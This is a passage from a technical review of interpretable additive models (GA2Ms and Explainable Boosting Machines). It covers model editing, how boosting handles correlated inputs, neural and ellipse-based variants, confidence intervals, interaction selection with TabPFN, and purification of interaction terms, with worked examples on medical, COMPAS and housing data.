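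These results weaken the argument that visible errors will be corrected. The asthma term contradicts what every doctor knows, but a spike at age 38 looks wrong only to someone who asks what could have caused it.

### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduces GAM Changer, a program for editing the curves of a GAM in a web browser. The user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, or replace it with a straight line or the closest curve that never falls. After each edit, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for all cases, for the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows how the affected cases differ from the rest. An edit for elderly patients, for example, affects more women than men. The program records every edit, and the user must review them all before saving the model.

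A physician on the team used the program on a model that predicts whether a child needs treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The data came from 26,564 children, and the model had an AUC of 0.865. The temperature curve peaked at 96°F. There is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F, so the physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F. The team suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether drugs would reduce the fever, and so started sepsis treatment after the period the model covered. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate how sick these children were.

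Seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media also evaluated GAM Changer. They found it easy to use and said it would fit into their work, but their opinions cannot show whether edited models lead to better decisions. The disagreement among the doctors in Münster suggests that another physician might have edited the sepsis model differently, though GAM Changer's edit history lets a colleague see and reverse the edits.

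### How readable are heat maps?

The best evidence that people can read heat maps comes from the Münster study, in which the doctors did about as well with them as with curves. But each doctor saw only four heat maps, which the researchers had picked from 34 because they contained relevant medical information. While choosing them, the researchers found that heat maps were often harder to interpret than curves. Many showed only faint colours, partly because all the plots shared one scale, and the highest and lowest points were difficult to find by eye. The doctors' most frequent complaints included weak signals and blurred boundaries in the heat maps, although several comments praised the colours.

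Kaur and colleagues did not test heat maps, because their GAM had no interactions. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2025) also concerns curves. It aimed to relate the mental effort of reading a plot to visual features such as the number of peaks and valleys. Its 57 participants read values from plots, ranked the plots by effort and rated the effort on a nine-point scale. So the direct evidence for heat maps is that doctors can read facts from a few well-chosen examples after a short introduction.

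To understand how two inputs affect a prediction, a reader also has to add their main effects to the heat map. Caruana and colleagues read the pneumonia model's heat map for age and cancer as showing that, among patients with cancer, the risk is highest for the youngest and declines with age. The colours range from −0.2 to 0.5, so the map can lower the score by at most 0.7 between youth and old age. Over the same range, the age curve rises by about 0.6. Leaving aside any other pairs that involve age, the total score for patients with cancer can therefore fall by only about 0.1, and it may not fall at all. The questions in the Münster study dealt with one plot at a time, so they did not test whether doctors can combine a heat map with a curve.

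## Later ways of fitting the model, 2019 to 2026

The fitting program, as well as the data, affected what the doctors and data scientists in these studies saw. Most users now fit GA2Ms with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft released in 2019. Since then, researchers have replaced its trees with neural networks or simpler shapes, worked out how uncertain its curves are, and looked for better ways to choose which pairwise interactions to include.

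### The Explainable Boosting Machine

Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe the EBM as a fast implementation of the 2013 method. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, set out its steps in detail:

1. The program divides the range of each input into bins that hold about the same number of rows. Each category of a non-numerical input, such as a make of car, gets its own bin. The bins then stay fixed, so a curve is just a list with one number per bin.
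2. The model starts as a constant, and the program computes the residuals.
3. Using only the first input, the program fits a very small tree to the residuals. It multiplies the tree's predictions by a low learning rate and adds them to the first input's list. It then updates the residuals and does the same for the second input. After the last input, it starts again with the first. This is round-robin boosting.
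4. Once the curves are finished, FAST ranks the pairs, and the program fits surfaces for the best ones in the same way.

By default, the program holds back 15 percent of the rows to decide when to stop boosting.

An EBM can use bagging at two levels. Inner bagging averages several trees at each step, as in the 2012 method. Outer bagging repeats the whole fit on different samples of the rows and averages the finished models. Averaging usually makes a model harder to read, but the average of several EBMs is another EBM, because the program can average their lists bin by bin.

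For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommended 100 inner and 100 outer bags, which means growing 10,000 trees for every input in every round. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* now lists defaults of 14 outer bags and no inner bags, and reports no observable benefit from more outer bags. Using 20 inner bags can improve accuracy but makes fitting about 20 times slower.

The same guide sets the default number of pairs at three times the number of inputs for yes/no outputs and five times for numerical ones. A model with 20 inputs and a numerical output therefore has 100 heat maps by default. For numerical outputs, 25 to 50 pairs per input give the best accuracy on average, but that is too many to interpret, according to the guide. It suggests fitting more pairs than one wants to keep and then dropping the weakest.

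To make a prediction, the program finds the bin for each input, looks up the numbers for the curves and surfaces, adds them to the constant and applies the inverse of the link function. With 20 inputs and 100 pairs, this takes 120 lookups. EBMs are slower to train than similar models but among the fastest at prediction. At 1,024 bins per curve and 64 by 64 cells per surface, the tables for this model could contain about 430,000 numbers.

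### Correlated inputs and the order of fitting

Ordinary boosting greedily uses whichever input reduces the error most at each step. Nori and colleagues chose the round-robin order to lessen the effects of correlation between inputs, and the low learning rate so that it would not matter which input came first.

A lower learning rate makes the fit depend less on the order in which features are updated. Suppose, as an extreme case, that x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the output equals x₁, and each step fits a straight line instead of a tree. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step gives x₁ a slope of 0.5, the next gives x₂ half of what remains, and so on. The final slopes are 0.67 for x₁ and 0.33 for x₂, and they differ only because x₁ came first. With a learning rate of 0.01, they are 0.503 and 0.497.

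Sharing an effect equally is reasonable when the inputs are identical but can mislead when they differ. Suppose instead that x₂ has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. When round-robin boosting with very small steps has explained 97 percent of the variance, the slopes are 0.58 for x₁ and 0.40 for x₂. Further steps would move them towards the correct values of 1 and 0, but boosting may stop before then if the data are noisy. Greedy boosting would use only x₁ from the start.

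Round-robin boosting also gives every input some weight, useful or not. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, irrelevant inputs had more importance in an EBM than in a greedy method, even when they were uncorrelated with the relevant ones.

Greedy boosting can have the opposite problem and hide a real effect. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared the round-robin EBM with a greedy version, both without pairs. One data set, COMPAS, contains records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The two models had nearly the same AUC (0.743 for round-robin and 0.745 for greedy), but the round-robin model showed clear effects of race and the greedy model showed almost none. A reader of the greedy model might conclude that the data contain no racial pattern, when correlated inputs could have absorbed it.

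The greedy version also did worse for some small groups. On US census data, where the task is to predict high incomes, its loss was 5 percent higher overall than the round-robin model's, but 19 percent higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On COMPAS, its loss was 6 percent higher for Asian defendants and 2 percent lower for Native Americans, but these groups had only 31 and 11 members, too few to support a conclusion.

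The EBM has also become greedier. Since February 2024, its default has been to take ten greedy steps for every round-robin step, according to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. This can improve accuracy, but it may also change the curves, even on the same data, so the setting is worth checking when comparing a new EBM with one from before 2024. Chang and colleagues tested only the purely greedy and purely round-robin versions, so their results do not show how well the mixture reveals weak effects.

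Correlation also makes it harder to control a curve's shape. An analyst may require that predicted risk never fall as blood pressure rises. If the program enforces this during fitting, boosting can compensate through a correlated input, which hides the violation. InterpretML therefore recommends correcting the curve after fitting. This correction does not change the surfaces, so the analyst must also leave out pairs that include blood pressure.

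### Equally accurate models with different curves

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting a GAM on ten classification data sets. Four of the methods had average AUCs within 0.002 of one another. The table shows these four and the greedy EBM.

| Method | Average AUC | Spread over inputs | Recovery of known curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, round-robin | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| XGBoost with two-leaf trees | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
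| Splines | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| FLAM (flat curves with few jumps) | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| EBM, greedy | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |

The third column is higher when a model spreads its effects over more inputs. For the last column, Chang and colleagues kept the inputs of six real data sets but generated new outputs from five types of GAM, so they knew the true curves. They scored each method from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and counted only its lowest score across the five types. The EBM recovered the curves much less well than XGBoost by this measure, although the two had the same AUC.

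Individual plots show the differences. On COMPAS, the predicted risk of reoffending rose strongly with length of stay in the spline model but did not change with it in FLAM. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the EBM and FLAM both showed a sharp drop in risk where a measure of oxygen uptake equals 332. This was the average value, filled in for patients without a measurement, who were mostly healthier. The spline could not follow such a sudden drop, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk for patients in that range.

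The tree-based models also showed dips in risk near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But in one of their simulations, the tree-based models showed a drop near 175 and jumps near 225 even though the true curve was smooth. This weakens the evidence that the dips in the real data reflect treatment thresholds.

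Chang and colleagues rank the methods on six criteria and place the EBM first, narrowly ahead of XGBoost. In their simulations, each method did best on data generated by a model of its own type, which suggests that the best choice depends on the true curves. Nobody knows the true curves for real data, so it is sensible to fit several kinds of GAM and compare their plots. A pattern that appears in only one model's plots may come from the method.

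### Neural networks in place of trees

Several later methods keep the additive formula but change how the program builds the curves and surfaces or chooses the pairs.

| Method | Curves and surfaces | Choice of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EBM (2019) | Boosted trees | FAST, after fitting the curves |
| Neural additive models (2021) | One small neural network per input | No pairs |
| GAMI-Net (2021) | One small network per input or pair | FAST, then removal of weak terms |
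| NODE-GAM (2022) | Trees trained like a neural network | Learned during training |
| GRAND-SLAMIN' (2023) | Trees trained like a neural network | Learned during training, with limits on which pairs can enter |
| BAM (2026) | Ellipses | Learned during training |

Neural networks learn through small changes to their weights that reduce the loss, so they cannot directly learn an all-or-nothing choice such as which input to use. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) uses a solution from NODE-GAM. Each term starts with a weighted average of all the inputs, and training adjusts the weights. Gradually lowering a setting called the temperature pushes the weight of one input towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The model can therefore choose its pairs while it fits the surfaces, without a separate ranking step.

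GAMI-Net keeps the ranking step but adds a final stage that adjusts all the curves and surfaces together. This avoids the problems caused by freezing the curves. In Hu and colleagues' simulation with 45 product terms, correlated inputs and 500,000 rows, GAMI-Net had a mean squared error of 0.261, compared with about 0.69 for the EBM. In another simulation, the EBM drew a U-shaped curve for an input with no effect of its own, and GAMI-Net's final stage reduced this curve to almost nothing.

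The final stage cannot add a pair that FAST missed. In the simulation where FAST missed two sine-wave interactions, GAMI-Net had an error of 0.443, compared with 0.270 for Hu and colleagues' own method, which found both.

GAMI-Net's curves are smoother than an EBM's and can also show a different pattern. On hourly bicycle rental data, the EBM's curve for the hour of the day had two peaks, but GAMI-Net's did not because the model had put them into a pairwise interaction surface instead.

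### Surfaces that a reader can describe in eight numbers

Koike argues that being able to plot a surface is not enough. The surfaces of an EBM or NODE-GAM often have irregular contours and small local bumps, which makes them hard to compare with what experts know. In a Bivariate Additive Model (BAM), each surface is therefore a single smooth hill or valley:

f(x₁, x₂) = a · exp(−½ (h₁²/λ₁ + h₂²/λ₂))

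Here a is the height, which is negative for a valley. The distances h₁ and h₂ are measured from the centre along two perpendicular axes, which can be rotated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the width along each axis. The contours are ellipses. To make the shape more flexible, Koike allows a different width on each side of the centre. Each surface then has eight parameters: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths. The model has no separate curves, but a term that uses the same input twice becomes a curve.

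For example, a BAM trained on 712 passengers of the *Titanic* has three surfaces. The first is a hill centred on women in first class, and the second is a valley centred on older passengers in third class. The third adds to the score of women who travelled without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the constant and the three surfaces add up to −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92 on the log-odds scale, which is a 13 percent chance of survival. Almost all of the −1.92 comes from the second surface.

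Koike tested BAM models with 15 surfaces on six data sets. On the bicycle data, adding pairs to an EBM roughly halved its RMSE, from 99.8 to 49.4 rentals. BAM's RMSE was 66.0, so it achieved about two thirds of that gain. It did so with about a fifth as many plots, since an EBM with default settings has 13 curves and 65 surfaces for the 13 inputs in this table. On California house prices, BAM was slightly less accurate than an EBM without pairs, with an RMSE of 0.589 standard deviations compared with 0.550.

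The simple shape has other drawbacks. A product such as x₁x₂, with both inputs centred on zero, is high in two opposite corners and low in the other two, so BAM needs several overlapping hills and valleys to represent it, which a reader must add up mentally. Training is also sensitive to its random starting values. Koike trained each model ten times and kept the run with the lowest training loss, but left open whether different sets of ellipses can give nearly the same predictions. No readers took part in the study, so the claim that BAM is easier to understand rests on comparing the plots.

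Other researchers simplify the curves instead. For example, *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) builds them from a few rules, such as whether a laboratory value exceeds a threshold.

### How uncertain is a curve?

An EBM plot usually has error bars, which show the standard deviation of the curves across the outer bags. In Bosschieter and colleagues' models of pregnancy complications, the error bars come from 25 bags.

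These error bars can be much too narrow. By default, each bag contains a random 85 percent of the rows, so any two bags share most of their rows. If one computes a plain average on each bag, the standard deviation of those averages is only about 42 percent of the true standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if one collected new data each time. A curve made of trees is more complicated than an average, but the same overlap affects it.

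A common alternative is the bootstrap. The analyst draws as many rows as the table contains, with replacement, and refits the model, repeating this a few hundred times to see how much the curves vary. But Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, point out that this is slow and that no theory guarantees the resulting bands. Statisticians do not know how most boosting methods behave as the sample grows.

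Fang and colleagues, who include Hooker, therefore change the boosting step. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree t to the current curve f, multiplied by a learning rate λ. Their version takes a moving average instead:

f_b = ((b − 1)/b) f_{b−1} + (λ/b) t_b

After b rounds, the curve f is λ times the average of all b trees, which makes it too flat. Each tree fits the output y minus f, so if the trees fit perfectly, f settles where f = λ(y − f), which gives f = λy/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the curve has half its proper height, and multiplying it by 2 corrects this. A second version of the algorithm avoids the problem by not subtracting an input's own curve when fitting that input's trees.

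Because of the averaging, the height of a curve at any point x converges to a weighted sum of the training outputs, Σ rᵢ(x) yᵢ. The weights depend on how often each row falls into the same leaf as x. When many rows each have a small weight, the central limit theorem applies and the height is approximately normally distributed. Its 95 percent confidence interval is

f(x) ± 1.96 σ √(Σ rᵢ(x)²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. One fit is enough to calculate the interval. The program works with bins instead of rows, so the time for this calculation does not grow with the size of the table.

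Fang and colleagues also prove that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to p·n^(−2/3), where p is the number of inputs and n the number of rows. No method can achieve a better rate for additive functions whose curves have limited steepness. With eight times as many rows, the error falls to a quarter, however many inputs there are. For an earlier version of the method without the additive restriction, the proven rate was n^(−1/(p+1)). With ten inputs, cutting that bound to a quarter would take about four million times as many rows.

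They compared the second version of their algorithm with a bootstrapped EBM on 1,000 rows of artificial data. The intervals were meant to have 95 percent coverage.

| Inputs | Method | RMSE | Coverage | Average width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | EBM with 250 bootstrap samples | 0.514 | 29% | 0.39 | 26.4 |
| 5 | Averaged trees | 0.661 | 95% | 2.61 | 3.0 |
| 20 | EBM with 250 bootstrap samples | 0.583 | 51% | 0.80 | 43.1 |
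| 20 | Averaged trees | 1.004 | 95% | 3.90 | 11.6 |

The new intervals have the right coverage and take less time to compute, but the EBM's predictions are more accurate, especially with 20 inputs. The comparison may also be unfair to the bootstrap. The new intervals are about 3.9 times as wide as the RMSE, as one would expect of intervals that cover individual outcomes, noise included. Bootstrapped bands measure only how much the model varies between refits, so they would miss many individual outcomes even if they covered the curves correctly.

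The theory assumes that the true function is additive and that its curves have no jumps, so it does not cover sudden changes such as the drop at 332 in the intensive-care data. It also applies only to numerical outputs and to curves. Fang and colleagues expect it to extend easily to pairs whose inputs appear in no other term, but surfaces that share inputs with other terms need further conditions to make the split unique. A typical GA2M still has no bands with a comparable guarantee.

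Even a correct band shows only how much the curve would change with new data, not with another fitting algorithm. On COMPAS, a greedy EBM could have a narrow band around its nearly flat curve for race while a round-robin EBM has a narrow band around a different curve.

### Choosing pairs with a tabular foundation model

FAST judges each pair using a model with four cells. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a much more powerful model to choose the interactions. Their method, TabDistill, starts with a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables so that it can predict on a new one without further training. They mainly used TabPFN, which was pretrained entirely on artificial tables.

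TabDistill gives TabPFN the data, and for each row a program called SPEX hides different combinations of inputs and records how the prediction changes. Two inputs interact if hiding both changes the prediction by more or less than the sum of the changes from hiding each one alone. Testing every combination would take too long for large tables, so SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and looks for a short formula that reproduces the changes. TabDistill counts how often each interaction appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM. The EBM makes the final predictions without TabPFN, so people can still read the whole model.

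Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 79 data sets, 35 with numerical outputs and 44 with classes, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 inputs. They compared nine ways of choosing interactions: FAST, seven versions of TabDistill, and a method based on rules from a random forest. Each could choose one to eight interactions, and they were ranked by the accuracy of the resulting EBM, with lower ranks being better. On the data sets with numerical outputs, the main version of TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 for absolute error, compared with 4.64 for FAST. On those with classes, the average ranks were 3.05 and 3.81 for the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" cases that a model finds with the share of its "yes" predictions that are right.

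The advantage depends on how many interactions the model may include.

| Interactions in the model | Absolute error, TabDistill | Absolute error, FAST | AUC, TabDistill | AUC, FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 4.05 |
| 4 | 3.62 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 4.00 | 3.66 |
| 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.59 | 3.77 |

TabDistill helps most when the model can include only one interaction. When the model can include more, it matters less which interactions a method ranks first, and with six interactions FAST had the better rank for AUC. Ranks also do not measure the size of a difference, so a method that is slightly better on most data sets gets a good average rank even if the improvement makes no practical difference.

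TabDistill's selections were also somewhat more stable. When it identified interactions from 400 samples instead of 500, 75 percent of its eight selections stayed the same, compared with 60 percent for FAST.

TabDistill can also select groups of three inputs, which FAST cannot, so the comparison does not test only how well each method chooses pairs. In a data set of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, one group it selected was longitude, latitude and model type, because the geographical pattern of prices differed between sport and other models. A model with a three-input term is no longer a GA2M. The tests do not show how much of TabDistill's advantage would remain if it could choose only pairs.

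TabDistill takes much more computation than FAST, and any interaction that TabPFN wrongly detects can end up in the final model. With fewer than ten inputs, there are at most 36 pairs, so an analyst could instead fit them all and drop the weak ones. A better ranking would be more valuable for tables with hundreds of inputs, where FAST is less reliable, but Jia and colleagues did not test tables of that size.

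## Equal predictions, different plots: purification, 2020

In 2020, Lengerich and colleagues pointed out that one can add any curve to an input's main effect in a GA2M and subtract the same curve from an interaction that includes the input. This changes both plots but not the model's predictions. Their remedy, purification, rewrites a fitted model so that its terms satisfy the conditions of Hooker's weighted decomposition.

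### One function, four sets of plots

For any function h of x₁ alone,

f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [f₁₂(x₁, x₂) − h(x₁)]

*pureGAM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case in which h equals −f₁. The curve for x₁ is then flat, and the heat map contains the whole effect. A reader of these plots would think x₁ matters only in combination with x₂. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable, because its predictions do not determine its terms.

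Lengerich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of two yes/no inputs. Suppose the inputs record whether a patient takes each of two drugs, and the risk score is +0.25 for patients who take exactly one of them and −0.25 for everyone else. All four versions in the table produce these scores.

| Version | Constant | Main effect of each drug (not taken / taken) | Interaction, neither drug | Interaction, one drug | Interaction, both drugs |
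|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B | −0.75 | +0.25 / −0.25 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −0.25 | 0 / 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 / 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Each drug's main effect raises the score by 0.5 in version A and lowers it by 0.5 in version B. In versions C and D, neither drug has a main effect.

Ordinary regression with a product term has a similar problem. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1. If the inputs are independent and have a standard normal distribution, the product term accounts for a third of the variance in the first form and all of it in the second. An analyst can switch between the two forms by measuring the inputs from a different zero point.

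Requiring every term to average zero does not solve this when the inputs are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the products (x₁ − 1)(x₂ + 0.5) and (x₁ + 0.5)(x₂ − 1) both average zero. But writing the function with the first product gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.5, and writing it with the second gives 2.

### Moving effects out of the interactions

A heat map shows a pure interaction if every row and every column has a weighted mean of zero, where each cell's weight is the share of cases that fall into it. With equal weights, only version D meets this condition.

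The algorithm works on any model whose terms are tables of numbers, as they are in an EBM or a set of boosted trees:

1. For each row of an interaction table, compute the weighted mean. Subtract it from every cell in the row and add it to the main effect at that row's value.
2. Do the same for each column, using the other input's main effect.
3. Repeat both steps until all the row and column means are zero, or close enough.
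4. Subtract each main effect's weighted mean from its curve and add it to the constant.

Every step adds to one term exactly what it subtracts from another, so the predictions cannot change. If the model contains interactions among three or more inputs, the algorithm starts with those that involve the most inputs and then moves to those with fewer.

Purification also makes it safer to delete a term such as the curve for race, because it moves any part of the interactions that depends on race alone into that curve. Correlated inputs may still act as proxies for race.

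### The AND function

The AND function equals 1 if two yes/no inputs are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its components depend on how often each combination of inputs occurs.

| | All four combinations equally common | Inputs usually equal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of (0, 0) and of (1, 1) | 0.25 each | 0.4 each |
| Probability of (0, 1) and of (1, 0) | 0.25 each | 0.1 each |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.4 |
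| Main effect of each input (at 0 / at 1) | −0.25 / +0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 |
| Interaction where the inputs are equal | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| Interaction where they differ | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| Interaction's share of variance | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The function is the same in both columns, and only the data differ. When the inputs are usually equal, either one is a good predictor of whether both are 1. The main effects can therefore reproduce the function to within 0.1 in 80 percent of cases, and they are off by 0.4 in the other 20 percent.

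The main effects are the same in both columns only because the example is symmetrical. If x₂ were 1 in 90 percent of cases, independently of x₁, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 would raise its main effect by 0.9 instead of 0.5.

The next table follows the algorithm when the inputs are usually equal. It starts with the whole function in the interaction.

| Interaction table | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
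|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After subtracting the row means (x₁) | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| After subtracting the column means (x₂) | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| After a second pass | 0.12 | −0.31 | −0.49 | 0.08 |
| Final values | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

The row for x₁ = 1 starts with a mean of 0.8 because the cell containing 1 is four times as common as the cell containing 0. Subtracting the column means changes the row means again, so one pass is not enough.

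With equal weights, the OR function, which equals 1 if at least one input is 1, has the same main effects as AND. Its interaction has the same pattern with the signs reversed, and its constant is 0.75.

Purification changes how to read a 2016 study by Wright, Ziegler and König, which tested whether random forests can learn interactions between genetic variants and reached a pessimistic conclusion. One of their artificial data sets, labelled "interaction only", used the product x₁x₂, which is the AND function and also has main effects. Another, labelled "synergistic", used x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. After purification with equal weights, the two interactions are equally strong, but the main effects in the second data set are three times as strong as in the first. Lengerich and colleagues therefore read the results more optimistically, concluding that among equally strong interactions, forests more readily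 detect those whose inputs have strong main effects.

### How fast the algorithm converges

A single pass over the rows and columns is enough when the weights are equal or the two inputs are independent, because subtracting the column means then leaves the row means at zero.

For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues give a proof that the remaining row and column means at least halve with each pass, which is too optimistic for strongly correlated inputs. In the AND example, each pass multiplies the remaining means by the square of the correlation between the inputs. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the correlation is 0.6, so 36 percent remains after each pass. With probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, the correlation is 0.96, so each pass removes only 8 percent. Reducing the remainder to 1 percent takes 57 passes, which is still very little computation.

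In tests on random tables, almost all of the movement happened in the first pass. These tests used equal or random weights, so they probably did not include correlations as strong as those between some real inputs.

Under suitable conditions the final result is unique, so it does not depend on the order in which the rows and columns are processed. Purification is also linear, so an analyst can purify the models from an EBM's outer bags before or after averaging them and get the same plots, as long as the weights are the same.

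Microsoft's InterpretML package offers the algorithm as a separate function, *purify*. The user supplies the table and the weights, and by default the function processes the inputs in random order to avoid favouring one of them, according to its documentation. Version 0.6.2 moved the function from a research folder to the package's public utilities in June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*. Krúpová and colleagues do not use the algorithm in their 2026 analysis of car insurance. They acknowledge that the terms of a GAM with interactions are not unique, but consider the problem beyond the scope of their work.

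### Three data sets

Lengerich and colleagues purified a GA2M from InterpretML and an XGBoost model with trees of depth two. The GA2M fits its main-effect curves before its interaction surfaces. Trees of depth two can contain pairwise interactions, but XGBoost does not fit main effects first. If a tree splits on age and then on blood pressure, its whole contribution goes into the table for that pair, including any effect of age alone. Purification therefore changed the XGBoost plots much more than the GA2M plots.

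The first data set concerns COMPAS, a commercial program whose risk scores courts use in bail decisions. Lengerich and colleagues trained some models to imitate these scores and others to predict who actually reoffended. Many main effects taken directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in the GAMs and GA2Ms. After purification, the main effects of the depth-two trees agreed much better with those of the other models. An auditor who relied on the unpurified plots could have been wrong about whether an input raises or lowers the score.

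Purification cannot settle disagreements between models that make different predictions. The greedy and round-robin EBMs that Chang and colleagues compared on COMPAS data contained no interactions, so purifying them would not have changed their differing curves for race.

The second data set contains the California house prices that Hooker used in 2007. In the unpurified heat map for latitude and longitude, the most expensive houses appeared to be in the Pacific Ocean, probably because the heat map included part of the main effects of both inputs. Prices are high at the latitude of Los Angeles and at the longitude of San Francisco, and these two lines cross in the ocean. Purification moved both effects into the separate curves for latitude and longitude, and the peak disappeared from the heat map. The model still predicts the same price for that point because the curves now include the effects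 removed from the heat map.

Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, measured the difference for a boosted tree model of the same prices. TreeSHAP, a popular method that does not purify its interactions, attributed 16 percent of the variance in predictions to the interaction between latitude and longitude, while a purified decomposition attributed 4 percent.

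The third data set, MIMIC-III, contains intensive care records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Purification barely changed the GA2M's age curve but clearly changed XGBoost's. It also considerably changed the GA2M's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. This input takes part in many interactions, and its main effect receives a correction from each.

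A two-stage GA2M still needs purification, even though it fits its surfaces only to the residuals that the curves leave. These residuals average zero at every value of each input only if the curves fit as well as possible, and boosting usually stops before that point. For yes/no outcomes, the residuals are also differences in probability, while the surfaces add up on the log-odds scale, so a zero average on one scale does not guarantee a zero average on the other.

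Bénard's simulations also suggest that these corrections are often small. The terms of an EBM were close to those of the weighted decomposition, although the EBM gave some weight to inputs that had no effect.

### Which weights to use

Lengerich and colleagues call the choice of weights a critical step in interpreting a model. In their view, the correct weights are the true distribution of the data, but analysts seldom know it. They compared three estimates:

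- Uniform weights treat all cells as equally common.
- Empirical weights use the share of training rows in each cell.
- Laplace weights combine the other two, so that cells without any rows still have some weight.

On the COMPAS data, the strength of the main effects varied considerably with the weights. The paper is inconsistent about whether their signs also changed. In the intensive-care models, the shape of the curve for blood urea nitrogen near 50 depended on the weights.

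Uniform weights, like partial dependence, let predictions for impossible cases such as pregnant men affect the result. Empirical weights avoid this but are unreliable when there are few rows per cell. An EBM surface with 64 bins per input has 4,096 cells, so a table of 10,000 rows averages 2.4 rows per cell. If the inputs are correlated, many cells will be empty. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that the components may no longer be unique when some combinations never occur. Laplace weights avoid this problem by giving every cell some weight, but they also let predictions that no data support affect the result.

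The difficulty is smaller for a GA2M, because purifying a pair requires only the joint distribution of its two inputs, while decomposing a model with interactions of every order can require the joint distribution of all inputs. Purification is also quick enough to repeat with several sets of weights, so an analyst can check which features of a curve depend on the weights.

### Rougher curves

Purified main effects can be less smooth than the original ones. Since purification does not change the model, the roughness must already have been in the interactions, where it is harder to see. Each row of an interaction's heat map contains only a small part of the data, so the row's mean is partly noise, and purification adds that noise to the main effect's curve.

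Lengerich and colleagues conclude that tree-based models tend to estimate interactions with high variance, and suggest that smoothing these terms could improve the models' accuracy. In their preliminary tests, simplifying the purified main effects made them easier to read and sometimes slightly improved accuracy on test data. A jagged purified curve can therefore be a sign that the original, smoother plot made the model look more stable than it was. But the jagged curve is also harder to interpret, and some of its jumps have no meaning.

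### Fitting pure terms from the start

Other researchers build the condition into the fitting procedure. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) does so because the estimates of the individual components would otherwise be unstable, and notes that neural additive models have similar problems. Sun and colleagues' pureGAM fits all curves and surfaces together. For numerical inputs, it penalizes a surface if its average at any value of one of its inputs differs from zero. It encodes categorical inputs so that the condition always holds.

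Sun and colleagues also show that a weaker condition does not determine a unique decomposition. GAMI-Net encourages each interaction to be uncorrelated only with the two fitted main effects, rather than with every function of either input alone. Suppose F(x) = x₁x₂, and the data are uniform on the triangle where both inputs are positive and their sum is at most 1. GAMI-Net's condition is satisfied if x₂ has the main effect (x₂ − 1/3)/10 and x₁ has none, but also if x₁ has the main effect (x₁ − 1/3)/10 and x₂ has none. Under the full condition, both inputs have the same main effect, x/2 − 3x²/8 − 5/48.

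On 23 real data sets, pureGAM was more accurate than an EBM on 18 and more accurate than GAMI-Net on 17. Likely reasons are that pureGAM fits its terms jointly and includes all pairs, while the other two methods select some. The purity of its terms cannot explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues prove that requiring pure terms does not change the lowest error a model can reach.

Purified heat maps still require careful reading. Sun and colleagues used pureGAM to predict how long people take to complete online questionnaires, from 13,080 examples. They simplified one interaction to four cells:

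| | Up to 35 choice questions | More than 35 choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 text questions | −1.7 minutes | +2.0 minutes |
| More than 10 text questions | +3.1 minutes | −3.7 minutes |

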